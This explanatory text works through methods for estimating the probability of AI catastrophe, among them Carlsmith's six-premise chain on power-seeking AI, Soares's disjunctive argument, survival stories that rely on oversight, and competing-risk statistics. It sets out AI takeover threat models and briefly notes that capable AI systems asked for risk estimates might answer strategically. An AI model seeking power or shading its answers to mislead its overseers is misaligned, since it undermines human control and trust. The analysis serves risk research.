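Experts may disagree about a diagram's structure before they estimate any probabilities. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers were reluctant to accept his division of the problem into six steps, and the MTAIR model has no result for them. Barrett and Baum describe one of their gates inconsistently. They write that containment fails if either the limits on an AI's self-improvement or the measures to confine a superintelligent AI fail, then restate the condition so that both must fail. If each had an independent 50% chance of failing, containment would fail 75% of the time on the first reading and 25% on the second.

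In another part of the tree, Barrett and Baum leave a gate undecided because researchers disagree about whether a seed AI would need all of several safety measures, such as safe goals and goals that stay the same as it improves, or only one. They label the gate "AND/OR?" and suggest giving a probability to each possibility. Suppose there are four measures, each with an independent 30% chance of failing. If any one of them is enough for safety, the chance of overall failure is 0.8%. If all four are necessary, it is 76%. An analyst who thinks the two structures are equally likely would put the chance at about 38%, far from the estimate under either structure.

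*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, recommends that groups build several models with different structures and compare the results, as weather forecasters and epidemiologists do. Two models might give different estimates of the expected damage but the same answer about which of three policies would reduce it most, and that could be enough for a decision. If the policy rankings also differ, the comparison at least shows which assumption is responsible.

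This reply works well for choosing between policies, but less well for estimating a total. Weather forecasters can give more weight to models that have predicted well, but no model of AI catastrophe has a track record. The paper also suggests that agreement between models built on different assumptions should increase confidence in the result. How much it should increase confidence depends on how different the assumptions are. The field is small enough that the paper's co-authors include people who built SaferAI's models and people who built Berkeley's network, so the models could be wrong for the same reasons.

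A Bayesian network also can't contain loops, which makes feedback hard to represent. If attackers use AI to write better phishing emails, for example, companies will improve their filters and the attackers will adapt. A modeller can use separate nodes for each year, or keep the network simple and update it often. Separate nodes require many more estimates, and workshop participants doubted the field had enough resources to keep its models up to date.

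### Missing branches

A fault tree assigns no probability to a route that nobody has thought of. This matters more for an AI system, which people can use for almost anything, than for a reactor, because engineers can largely list a reactor's parts and ways of failing in advance. SaferAI's researchers modelled nine of the 560 combinations allowed by their categories of attackers, targets and methods. They favoured attacks with historical precedents, so entirely new kinds of attack are especially likely to be missing.

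The usual remedy is to add a branch for everything else. ASI-PATH has many nodes labelled "other", and Bayesian networks can include a *leak*, the probability that the outcome occurs even if none of the listed causes does. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a leak would normally be appropriate but set it to zero to keep the models simple. They argue that new kinds of attack probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That seems reasonable for ransomware, but much less so for AI catastrophes over several decades.

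In the 2020 survey of AI researchers, "other scenarios" had a median share of 20%, which gives some idea of how large a leak might be. If the listed branches of a tree had a combined probability of 21% and made up 80% of the risk, the total would be about 26%.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* accepts that many current models may work only as lower limits on the risk. According to the paper, a lower limit is good enough for comparing policies or finding the most important pathways, but not for showing that a system is safe. The limit holds only if the listed branches don't overstate the risk. If an analyst forgets a safeguard that would have stopped an attack, an AND gate is missing a condition and the total will be too high.

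### Too many numbers to ask for

In a Bayesian network, a node with ten yes-or-no parents needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations of their values. No expert could sensibly estimate that many probabilities for one event.

A *noisy OR gate* reduces the number to ten. The expert estimates how likely each parent would be to cause the event on its own, and the gate combines these probabilities as if the causes acted independently. Suppose a cyberattack, an accident and a false alarm could each start a war, with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 10%. The expert gives only these three probabilities, instead of the eight that a full table would need. If all three happened, the chance of war would be 1 − 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 49.6%.

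But the gate underestimates the risk when causes are dangerous only in combination. In Kasirzadeh's story of a slow collapse, society might survive any one of the five pressures on its own. An expert would then give each pressure alone a zero probability of causing collapse, and the gate would return zero for all five together.

Even with such shortcuts, getting the estimates takes a lot of work. SaferAI's model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms has ten factors, and the researchers asked about five levels of AI ability for each. Every expert therefore had to make 50 estimates, explain them and then revise them after a discussion. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. To save effort, the researchers don't ask how AI would change any step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time.

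For the other eight models, SaferAI used a large language model to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. In the ransomware model, where a comparison with humans was possible, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. A human expert reviewed its answers for implausible values. Asking an AI system how dangerous AI systems are is circular, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warns that more capable systems might give biased or even strategic answers.

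Accounting for dependence requires more estimates, because five uncertain quantities have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten quantities have 45. Most current models assume no such correlations. According to the workshop paper, this assumption is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. But including a correlation that nobody can estimate well may add more uncertainty than it removes. Many workshop participants therefore doubted that extra detail was worthwhile with so little data, and saw a case for simpler models that aim only for the right order of magnitude.

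## Chains of conditional probabilities

A forecaster who can't supply all the numbers a large network needs can instead describe one route to catastrophe as a chain of steps that must all happen. She estimates the probability of each step and multiplies the results. The answer is correct only if she judges each step on the supposition that every earlier one has happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

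This is the *chain rule*, which extends Anna's multiplication rule to any number of steps. Like that rule, it doesn't assume the steps are independent. Most chains follow the order of events because it is easier to judge whether a government would shut down an escaped AI system than to reason backwards from the government's failure to the escape.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The six-step argument behind the MTAIR model is a chain of this kind. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power for themselves would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and judged each premise on the supposition that all the earlier ones were true:

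| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
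| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The conditions matter most for the fourth and fifth premises. Carlsmith expects people to try hard to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes, but he thinks the less responsible developers will take the risk if the incentives are strong and dangerous systems are much easier to build than safe ones. A trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far less serious than losing control of the world. But by that point people would already have failed to heed many warnings, and his 40% for the fifth premise reflects both considerations.

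Carlsmith calls these numbers unstable. When he entered low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't break the new figure down there, but small increases in the premises' probabilities could produce it. For example, raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%.

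Carlsmith also describes estimates based on the six premises as lower bounds, because AI systems could seize power even if some of the premises were false. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy one by accident. Systems less capable than those he defines might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for these cases. He leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI, or in which misaligned systems do fatal harm without seeking power. So if his six numbers are right, the total risk from AI must be higher than 5%.

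### Discounting the same hope three times

Carlsmith's product would be much harder to defend if he had estimated the probability of each premise without assuming the earlier ones were true. Suppose a forecaster thinks catastrophe requires three failures: a company releases a dangerous system, nobody acts on the early warnings, and the authorities fail to shut the system down. She thinks the world is equally likely to handle AI carefully or carelessly. Each failure has a 20% chance in a careful world and an 80% chance in a careless one, and within either world the failures are independent.

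| Failure | Careful world | Careless world | Judged on its own | Given the earlier failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous release | 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Warnings ignored | 20% | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| Shutdown fails | 20% | 80% | 50% | 76.5% |
| All three | 0.8% | 51.2% | 12.5% | 26% |

Multiplying the three marginal probabilities gives 12.5%, less than half the correct figure of 26%. This calculation discounts the risk at all three steps for the same reason, that the world may be careful. But a dangerous release would be evidence of carelessness. It would lower the forecaster's probability of a careful world from 50% to 20%, and ignored warnings would then lower it to 6%, leaving her little reason to discount the risk at the third step.

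Counting the same reason for hope twice in a chain of conditional probabilities makes the product too low, just as counting the same possibility twice makes a sum too high.

A later step can also be less likely given that the earlier steps have happened. If a dangerous release frightened governments into preparing, a shutdown might be less likely to fail, and multiplying the marginal probabilities would then overstate the risk.

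### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks people make this kind of mistake so often that they should stop using chains altogether. The wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy* sets out his argument using an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

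Yudkowsky finds three errors in estimates like this. People fail to condition each stage on the earlier ones, or they condition but adjust the probability too little, because imagining a surprise is much less convincing than seeing one. They treat a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. Trump, for instance, won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth stage. People also prefer to give each stage a middling probability, so anyone who wants a low final estimate can get one by adding stages.

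The last error is easy to quantify. If someone never assigns more than 80% to any step, the probability of a six-step chain can't exceed about 26%, and the probability of a twenty-step chain can't exceed about 1%, whatever the subject.

However, Trump's nomination is weak evidence against the method, because Yudkowsky picked a forecast that went wrong, and the wiki entry concedes that a low probability may have been reasonable in August 2015. The better objection is that Silver's last two numbers were too low for a world in which Trump had won the first four stages. Readers can check other chains in the same way. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 38% chance of catastrophe if his first four premises come true. To check that figure, readers can imagine that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, and ask whether 38% still seems right.

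Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman on the chance that freezing one's body after death would lead to revival. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had made every step conditional on the earlier ones and knew of no second route worth including. He admitted that it is very hard to reason as though one had seen the earlier steps happen, and that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

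Kaufman still thinks chains are usually better than guessing the answer directly. Businesses use them to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and he says the results are fairly good. But a business can correct its estimates by counting how many visitors passed each step last month. Nobody can do that for the steps to an AI catastrophe, so errors in a chain like Carlsmith's can go uncorrected.

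The chain rule is a theorem, so Yudkowsky's objections apply to the probabilities people put into it. Estimating the final probability directly wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the estimator would still have to account for every condition and might forget some. Carlsmith makes this point in his discussion of the multiple-stage fallacy. He accepts that he may have underestimated how correlated his premises are, and that the number of premises may have affected his answer.

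As a partial check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises. He gave a 65% probability that the powerful systems would arrive, 35% that making them safe would be difficult, and 20% that a catastrophe would occur if both held. The product is 4.6%, close to his original 5.1%. He doubted that the exercise removed much bias, since he was already used to thinking in six premises and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

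### Which side gets the long list

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, accepted the six premises but gave them very different probabilities:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful systems are feasible | 65% | 65% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 75% |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 90% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 80% |
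| The loss is a catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| Product | 5% | 30% |

Lifland's total is almost six times Carlsmith's, though none of his estimates for the individual steps is more than twice Carlsmith's. He gave 35 to 40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI, including by routes outside the chain.

Lifland also thought the premises would lead readers to underestimate the risk, because they focus attention on whether some particular system will take over, while safety requires that nobody deploy such a system. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of deploying a system that disempowered humanity, the chance of at least one doing so would be 65%, but someone who pictured a typical developer might answer 10%. Lifland suggested working out which situations would be secure enough to rule out a takeover, and then estimating how likely humanity is to reach one.

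Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too much else, such as misuse and risks that have nothing to do with AI. But he agreed that his report could have put more weight on the need for a world where nobody deploys these systems. Lifland's point about the number of developers is a good one, and the same chain can account for it if forecasters estimate the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises for all deployed systems together, as Carlsmith worded them.

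Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, disagreed more strongly. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), he called the 5% estimate much too low. His own probabilities for a three-premise version of the argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

A year later, Soares (2022) explained in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* why he put the chance of ruin above 90%. He argued that survival requires many conditions. Governments and rival companies must leave some leading developer enough time to build a safe system, researchers must foresee every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it, and the developer must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones without leaking its technology. His argument is *disjunctive*, meaning that any one of many failures is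 enough to cause ruin, whereas Carlsmith's is *conjunctive*, because all six of its premises must hold. The reference entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Soares and Carlsmith as its examples.

Yudkowsky's objection also applies to Soares's list, but in the opposite direction. Someone who gives each of six conditions for survival a probability of at most 80% will conclude that ruin is at least 74% likely. Reluctance to give high probabilities lowers the estimate for whichever outcome requires every condition on the list to hold, whether that outcome is catastrophe or survival.

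Soares agrees that the conditions are correlated and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of their separate probabilities. He thinks one variable explains most of the correlation: whether humanity will become much more competent at handling AI than it has been at handling, for example, the Covid pandemic. However many problems he lists, his estimate of the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

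Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to clear every hurdle, and that otherwise it has an independent 30% chance of clearing each one. The marginal probability of clearing any given hurdle is then 37%. With ten hurdles, the probability of survival is just over 10%, whereas multiplying the marginal probabilities gives about 1 in 20,000.

Soares's estimate therefore depends mainly on his low opinion of human competence, and the length of his list adds less than it seems to. He also concedes that some conditions can substitute for others, since a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run company. The commenter titotal pointed out that the list omits another assumption, that an early AI system which turned against humanity would win. If such a system could lose, people could survive even after failing to meet the conditions.

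Soares is right that the mathematics doesn't make survival the default. A sceptic who rejects Carlsmith's chain because it has six uncertain steps still has to explain how humanity would survive, and that explanation may also have uncertain steps.

### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask for exactly that explanation. The three philosophers divide the ways humanity could survive AI into four stories:

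- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Doom happens only if all four fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads and tosses the next coin only after tails. The chance of doom is the product of the four chances of tails, each judged on the supposition that the earlier coins also landed tails. They illustrate the method with five imaginary people. The first four columns give the chance that each story succeeds if the ones before it have failed:

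| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The paper also considers a hesitant pessimist who gives each of the four stories a 5% to 25% chance, and it puts that person's probability of doom between about 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be about 32%, which is the chance that all four stories fail if each has a 75% chance of failing.

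Since each story faces serious difficulties, Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers and conclude that the chance of doom is significant, say at least 5%. By their calculation, if there is at most an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves humanity, then keeping the chance of doom below 5% requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works when both plateaus have failed.

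They define doom as extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to control their own lives. Their estimates cover a few thousand years, so they aren't comparable with Carlsmith's estimate for catastrophe by 2070. A technical plateau that lasted until 2100 would prevent the catastrophe in Carlsmith's estimate but might only delay the one in theirs.

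The three philosophers' method is also closer to Carlsmith's than it looks. Both multiply the probabilities of things going wrong, so both can count the same reason for hope several times. For example, a ban on dangerous research and reliable oversight both depend on competent governments. If humanity has already failed to agree on a ban, that is some evidence that it would fail at oversight too, and leaving out this evidence makes the estimated probability of doom too low.

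### Ways to survive that nobody listed

Carlsmith's total is too low if he missed a route to catastrophe, whereas the philosophers' total is too high if they missed a way to survive. Leonard Dung raises the second possibility in a published reply, *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*. He imagines a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile and beyond human control, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Humanity survives in this world even though nobody has aligned or disabled the hostile systems and there is no plateau.

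Adding a fifth story called "any other way to survive" would make the list complete, but Dung thinks it would not help much, because people can't sensibly estimate the probability of a category without knowing what is in it. Broadening the definition of oversight to include his example would help only if people considered such cases when they gave their estimates. He proposes treating estimates from the survival stories as an upper bound on the probability of doom and estimates from arguments like Carlsmith's as a lower bound.

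In their *Responses to Critics* (2025), Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound in principle, and they are happy to add Dung's example as a fifth story. But they doubt the overestimate is large. They compare their list of stories to a list of reasons a friend might skip a party, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. If he doesn't come, the reason is very likely to be on the list.

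If a missing story has a 20% chance of saving humanity after the first four have failed, it cuts the moderate optimist's probability of doom from 6.25% to 5% and the pessimist's from 65.6% to 52.5%. To halve either figure, the missing stories would need a 50% chance of succeeding where all the others had failed. That seems high, which supports the philosophers' reply. Their analogy supports it less well, because we have plenty of experience of people skipping parties but none of civilisations surviving extremely powerful AI.

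Calling the result an upper bound also assumes that each story ends in survival. In the same responses, Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the United States and China could fall into a nuclear war over an AI race without ever building powerful AI. Their scheme would count that as a plateau, but humanity might not survive it. Their figure is therefore an upper bound only for destruction by extremely powerful AI systems, and an estimate of the total risk from AI must also include cases like this one.

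### Checking one chain against the other

One set of beliefs must give the same answer whether a person calculates the chance of catastrophe or the chance of avoiding it. Carlsmith shows this in an appendix by turning each premise into its opposite. Humanity can escape his catastrophe at any of the six steps:

| Where the chain breaks | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can build the systems | 0.35 | 35.0% |
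| Incentives are weak | 0.65 × 0.20 | 13.0% |
| Safe systems aren't much harder to build | 0.52 × 0.60 | 31.2% |
| Damage stays below $1 trillion | 0.208 × 0.35 | 7.3% |
| Humanity keeps power | 0.1352 × 0.60 | 8.1% |
| The loss isn't a catastrophe | 0.0541 × 0.05 | 0.3% |

The six cases add up to 94.9%, and the original chain gives 5.1% for the catastrophe. Nearly 80 of those 95 points come from the first three steps, before any system has caused serious damage, which can be seen in the table but not from the product alone.

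These two answers agree automatically, because Carlsmith subtracted each probability from 100%. To use the comparison as a test, a person has to answer the survival questions without looking at her earlier numbers. Say she gives a 30% chance to an AI takeover that destroys humanity. A week later she goes through the four survival stories for the same outcome and period, and gives each a 50% chance if the ones before it fail. That puts doom at 6.25%, although she has already put one kind of doom at 30%. Dung points out that when a lower bound exceeds an upper bound like this, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. She can't tell which from the conflict alone, but she can look for the step where her two accounts of the future differ.

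A gap in the other direction isn't a contradiction. If her chain to takeover gives 5% and her survival stories leave a 48% chance of doom, the 43-point gap could come from routes to doom that the first chain left out, or from ways of surviving that the second left out. But if she can't name omissions that could plausibly account for the gap, she has probably misjudged some of the steps.

The test works only if the two answers cover every possibility. Suppose a forecaster uses Lifland's approach and gives a 60% chance that by 2070 the world will be secure against a takeover. This doesn't commit her to a 40% chance of catastrophe by then, because humanity might reach 2070 alive but still in danger. If she gives catastrophe a 5% chance, she must give this third outcome 35%, and she should check whether she believes that figure.

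Carlsmith (2023) reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, about the premises of his argument. It also asked them directly for the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence. Such answers are best compared one forecaster at a time, because a group's average probabilities for the premises need not multiply to its average probability for the whole chain.

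### Adding several chains

A chain covers one route, so estimating the total risk usually means combining several chains, many of which begin with the same step. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that someone builds extremely powerful AI. Conditional on that, she gives a 40% chance of a catastrophic takeover, 40% of catastrophic misuse and 20% of a catastrophic war. Her three chains then have probabilities of 20%, 20% and 10%.

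Adding the three chains' probabilities gives 50%, the same as the chance that powerful AI arrives at all. She would then be claiming that catastrophe is certain if powerful AI arrives, which she does not believe. Treating the chains as independent gives 42.4%, which is still too high.

She should count the shared step only once, as with the theft in the stolen-model example. If the three catastrophes are independent once powerful AI exists, the probability of at least one is 0.50 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8) = 35.6%.

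She can avoid assuming independence by putting the routes in order and judging each on the supposition that the earlier ones haven't happened. Dung recommends a similar adjustment before adding the probabilities of different "destruction stories". Suppose that with powerful AI but no takeover, she gives misuse 30%, and that with neither of those, she gives war 10%:

P(at least one) = 0.50 × [0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.10] = 0.311

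Each term inside the brackets covers only futures that the earlier terms leave out, so she can add the terms without double counting. The bracketed terms sum to 62.2%, and the overall estimate is about 31%.

Chains from different authors are harder to add because they may give the shared step different probabilities. One author might reasonably put the arrival of powerful AI at 65% and another at 30%. Before combining their chains, a forecaster has to choose a single probability for that step and check that both authors mean the same thing by "powerful". She also has to keep the later steps conditional on powerful AI arriving. If she gives its arrival a probability of 50% and it does arrive, that 50% becomes 100%, and her estimate of the total risk should double from 31% to 62%.

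## When one catastrophe prevents or causes another

Extinction can happen only once. If an engineered pathogen kills everyone in 2040, no AI system can do so in 2050, even if one otherwise would have. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of extinction through an AI takeover might therefore mean either the chance that a takeover would kill everyone if nothing else did, or the chance that a takeover will kill everyone before anything else does.

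Medical statisticians have long had to separate these two figures, because patients also die only once. They call an event a *competing risk* if it rules out the event they are studying. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (Austin, Lee and Fine, 2016) gives the example of patients who die of cancer and so can no longer die of heart disease.

### Two meanings of one estimate

*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the risk of an event if competing events were eliminated from its risk with those events left in place. In plainer terms, these are the *stand-alone* and *comes-first* probabilities.

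Both can be calculated from *cause-specific hazards* if the risks are independent. A cause-specific hazard is the rate at which one kind of event happens among those who have not yet experienced any kind. Multiplying this rate at each moment by the chance that no event has happened yet, and adding up the results to a given date, gives the *cumulative incidence*, which is the comes-first probability by that date.

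Suppose that over some period a takeover has a stand-alone probability of 20% and a pathogen one of 30%. (Both numbers are invented.) Suppose also that the two are independent and their hazards are constant. The hazard over the whole period is then:

h = −ln(1 − p)

This gives 0.223 for the takeover and 0.357 for the pathogen, or 0.580 together. The chance of extinction from either is 1 − e^(−0.580) = 44%, the same as the independence formula gives. Since the takeover contributes 38.5% of the combined hazard at every moment, it causes 38.5% of the extinctions:

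P(takeover comes first) = 0.385 × 0.44 = 0.169

| | Takeover | Pathogen | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone probability | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Comes-first probability | 16.9% | 27.1% | 44% |

The sums differ by 6 points because in 6% of futures (0.20 × 0.30) each extinction would have happened if the other hadn't. Each of those futures counts twice in the first row and once in the second.

Comes-first probabilities can be added, while independent stand-alone probabilities need the independence formula. Using that formula on the comes-first figures would give 39.4%, which is too low because it subtracts an overlap that those figures don't have. Adding one figure of each kind, 20% for the takeover and 27.1% for the pathogen, gives 47.1%, which is not a meaningful probability. The difference between the two kinds hardly matters for small risks. For example, stand-alone probabilities of 2%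 and 3% correspond to comes-first probabilities of 1.97% and 2.97%.

When the risks are large, the error can be obvious. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* (Kim, 2024) discusses 81 patients over 50 who had intensive treatment before a stem-cell transplant. A method that ignores competing risks gave a 58% chance of dying from the treatment within three years and a 50% chance of relapse. These sum to 108%, even though the study counted each patient under at most one of the two outcomes and some patients were alive and free of disease. The chances of each outcome happening first were 50% and 30%. The relapse figure fell more because many patients died from the treatment early, before they could relapse.

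A comes-first probability can also fall because another danger has grown. In a study of heart-failure patients by Austin and colleagues, those who also had cancer were less likely to die of heart disease, because cancer killed some of them first. Among patients still alive, cancer made almost no difference to the rate of deaths from heart disease. Similarly, if the pathogen's stand-alone probability rose from 30% to 60%, the takeover's comes-first probability would fall from 16.9% to 13.3%, though AI would be no safer.

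### Why data can't separate them

Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that knowing exactly how likely each catastrophe is to come first, at every date, doesn't determine how likely each would be on its own. Some set of independent risks would always produce the same comes-first probabilities, so a good fit between the data and a model with independent risks is no evidence that the risks are independent.

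For Kim's patients, for example, treating the 58% and 50% risks as independent gives a combined risk of 79%, almost exactly the correct 80%. But the method used to calculate those two figures would have produced this agreement no matter how the risks were related.

Tsiatis gives the example of an imaginary animal exposed to two diseases, where animals that resist one disease longer tend to resist the other for less time. In one version, the first disease alone would kill 63% of animals by age 10 (in arbitrary units). A statistician who saw only the actual deaths and assumed independence would put that figure at 86%.

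The comes-first figures for the takeover and the pathogen allow a wide range for the takeover's stand-alone probability. It is 16.9% if none of the futures that end with the pathogen would otherwise have ended in a takeover, and 44% if all of them would have. The 20% figure is correct only if the two catastrophes are independent. Bedford and Meilijson, in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, credit Peterson with the general version of these limits.

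*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) shows that, under certain conditions, data on how individuals differ overturn the negative result for two families of models. This is little help with extinction, because we can observe only one humanity.

A forecaster who wants only the total can avoid the problem by using comes-first probabilities throughout, but to decide what to prevent, she needs stand-alone probabilities. If someone eliminated the pathogen, the remaining risk would be the takeover's stand-alone probability. Under independence, the total would fall from 44% to 20%, which is 24 points rather than the 27.1 points of the pathogen's comes-first probability. If a takeover would have followed every time the pathogen came first, eliminating the pathogen would ultimately save nobody.

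She should also specify how the other danger disappears. Better vaccines might stop the pathogen without affecting AI systems. A world government that closed every suspicious laboratory might also prevent an AI takeover, or make one easier.

Many estimates are ambiguous on this point. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that powerful AI systems would become feasible by 2070, but it isn't clear whether the other 35% includes futures in which a nuclear war ends AI research first. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks used clearer wording, close to a comes-first question. Ezra Karger, one of its organisers, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that it asked how likely each danger was to be "responsible for human extinction" by various dates.

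### Catastrophes that leave survivors

A war that kills a million people doesn't prevent a later AI takeover, but extinction would prevent any later war or takeover. Statisticians call these *semi-competing risks*. In Kim's example, death prevents a later infection, but an infection doesn't prevent a later death.

When a catastrophe would leave survivors, the forecaster has to estimate how it would change the chance of a second one. Suppose a war with survivors has a 10% chance, and an AI takeover has a 5% chance if there is no war. If the war left governments too weak to control AI, the chance of a takeover after it might be 15%, making the overall chance of a takeover 6%. If the war destroyed the factories that make AI chips, the chance of a takeover after it might be only 1%, making the overall chance 4.6%. A forecaster who recorded only the first catastrophe would miss every takeover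 that followed a war.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* describes how a local failure might grow into a global catastrophe. Electricity supports communications, which support deliveries, hospitals and emergency services. If an AI-driven attack cuts the power and the phones fail, repair crews can't coordinate and the power stays off longer. A country might still have all the engineers and equipment it needs but be unable to get them to the right places.

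How far a cascade spreads depends heavily on how tightly the parts are linked. If each failure causes 0.5 further failures on average, one initial failure leads to two in total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If each causes 0.9, the total is ten. At an average of one or more, the cascade could continue until little was left to fail. These figures are illustrative, but because the total can rise so steeply, a history of small outages is a poor guide to the largest possible one. The paper cites models in which interdependent networks are more fragile than the same networks in isolation, but it cautions that these models don't establish a route to extinction. Real infrastructure has spare capacity and alternative suppliers, which can stop a cascade.

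### Existential outcomes with and without a catastrophe

Even a global catastrophe might not be existential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* counts three permanent outcomes as existential: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and the loss of humanity's influence over its own future. People could lose that influence gradually, by handing decisions to AI systems, without any catastrophe along the way. The paper therefore divides the total risk into two parts:

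P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

Q is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes if a catastrophe occurs. The two parts can't overlap, because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The paper gives no numbers, so these are invented:

| | Existential outcome | No existential outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2% | 18% | 20% |
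| No catastrophe | 3% | 77% | 80% |
| Total | 5% | 95% | 100% |

Here Q is 90%, because humanity avoids an existential outcome in 18 of the 20 percentage points of probability that include a catastrophe. Counting only the existential outcomes that involve a catastrophe gives a risk of 2%, which is less than half of the total existential risk.

Q is the probability that, after a catastrophe, humanity avoids all three of extinction, permanent collapse and loss of influence. Suppose the chances of avoiding each are 98%, 94% and 95% respectively. Multiplying these gives 87.5%, but Q can still be 90%, because some futures contain more than one of these outcomes.

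The top row also includes existential outcomes that the catastrophe didn't cause. Without a catastrophe, humanity has a 3.75% chance of an existential outcome (3 points out of 80). If the same gradual loss of influence would have happened in 3.75% of the futures with a catastrophe, it accounts for 0.75 of the top row's 2 points.

Q can be a misleading measure of progress. Suppose a policy cuts the risk of recoverable catastrophe by 10 of its 18 percentage points and the risk of unrecoverable catastrophe by half a point. The existential risk from catastrophes drops from 2% to 1.5%, but Q also falls, from 90% to 84%, which could be mistaken for a loss of resilience.

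The total falls by less than that half point because the policy moves 10.5 percentage points of probability into the bottom row, where humanity can still lose its influence gradually. If the chance of gradual loss within that row remains 3.75%, the row's contribution to the total rises from 3% to 3.4%, and the total falls only from 5% to 4.9%.

The 2022 tournament's published forecasts allow a rough estimate of part of this. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives median forecasts for catastrophe, defined as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, defined as AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. Superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of catastrophe and a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 12% and 3%. If every extinction would involve such a catastrophe, the superforecasters' figures imply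 that about 18% of catastrophes would end in extinction, and the experts' figures imply 25%. For the period to 2030, the shares are only 1% and 6%, so a value of Q estimated for one period may be wrong for another.

These ratios are approximate, because dividing one group median by another may not give the ratio that any individual would. They also leave out permanent collapse and the loss of human influence, with or without a catastrophe.

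### Converting between time horizons

Before combining estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100, a forecaster has to put them on one scale. If the yearly risk is constant, a probability p over T years becomes this over U years:

1 − (1 − p)^(U/T)

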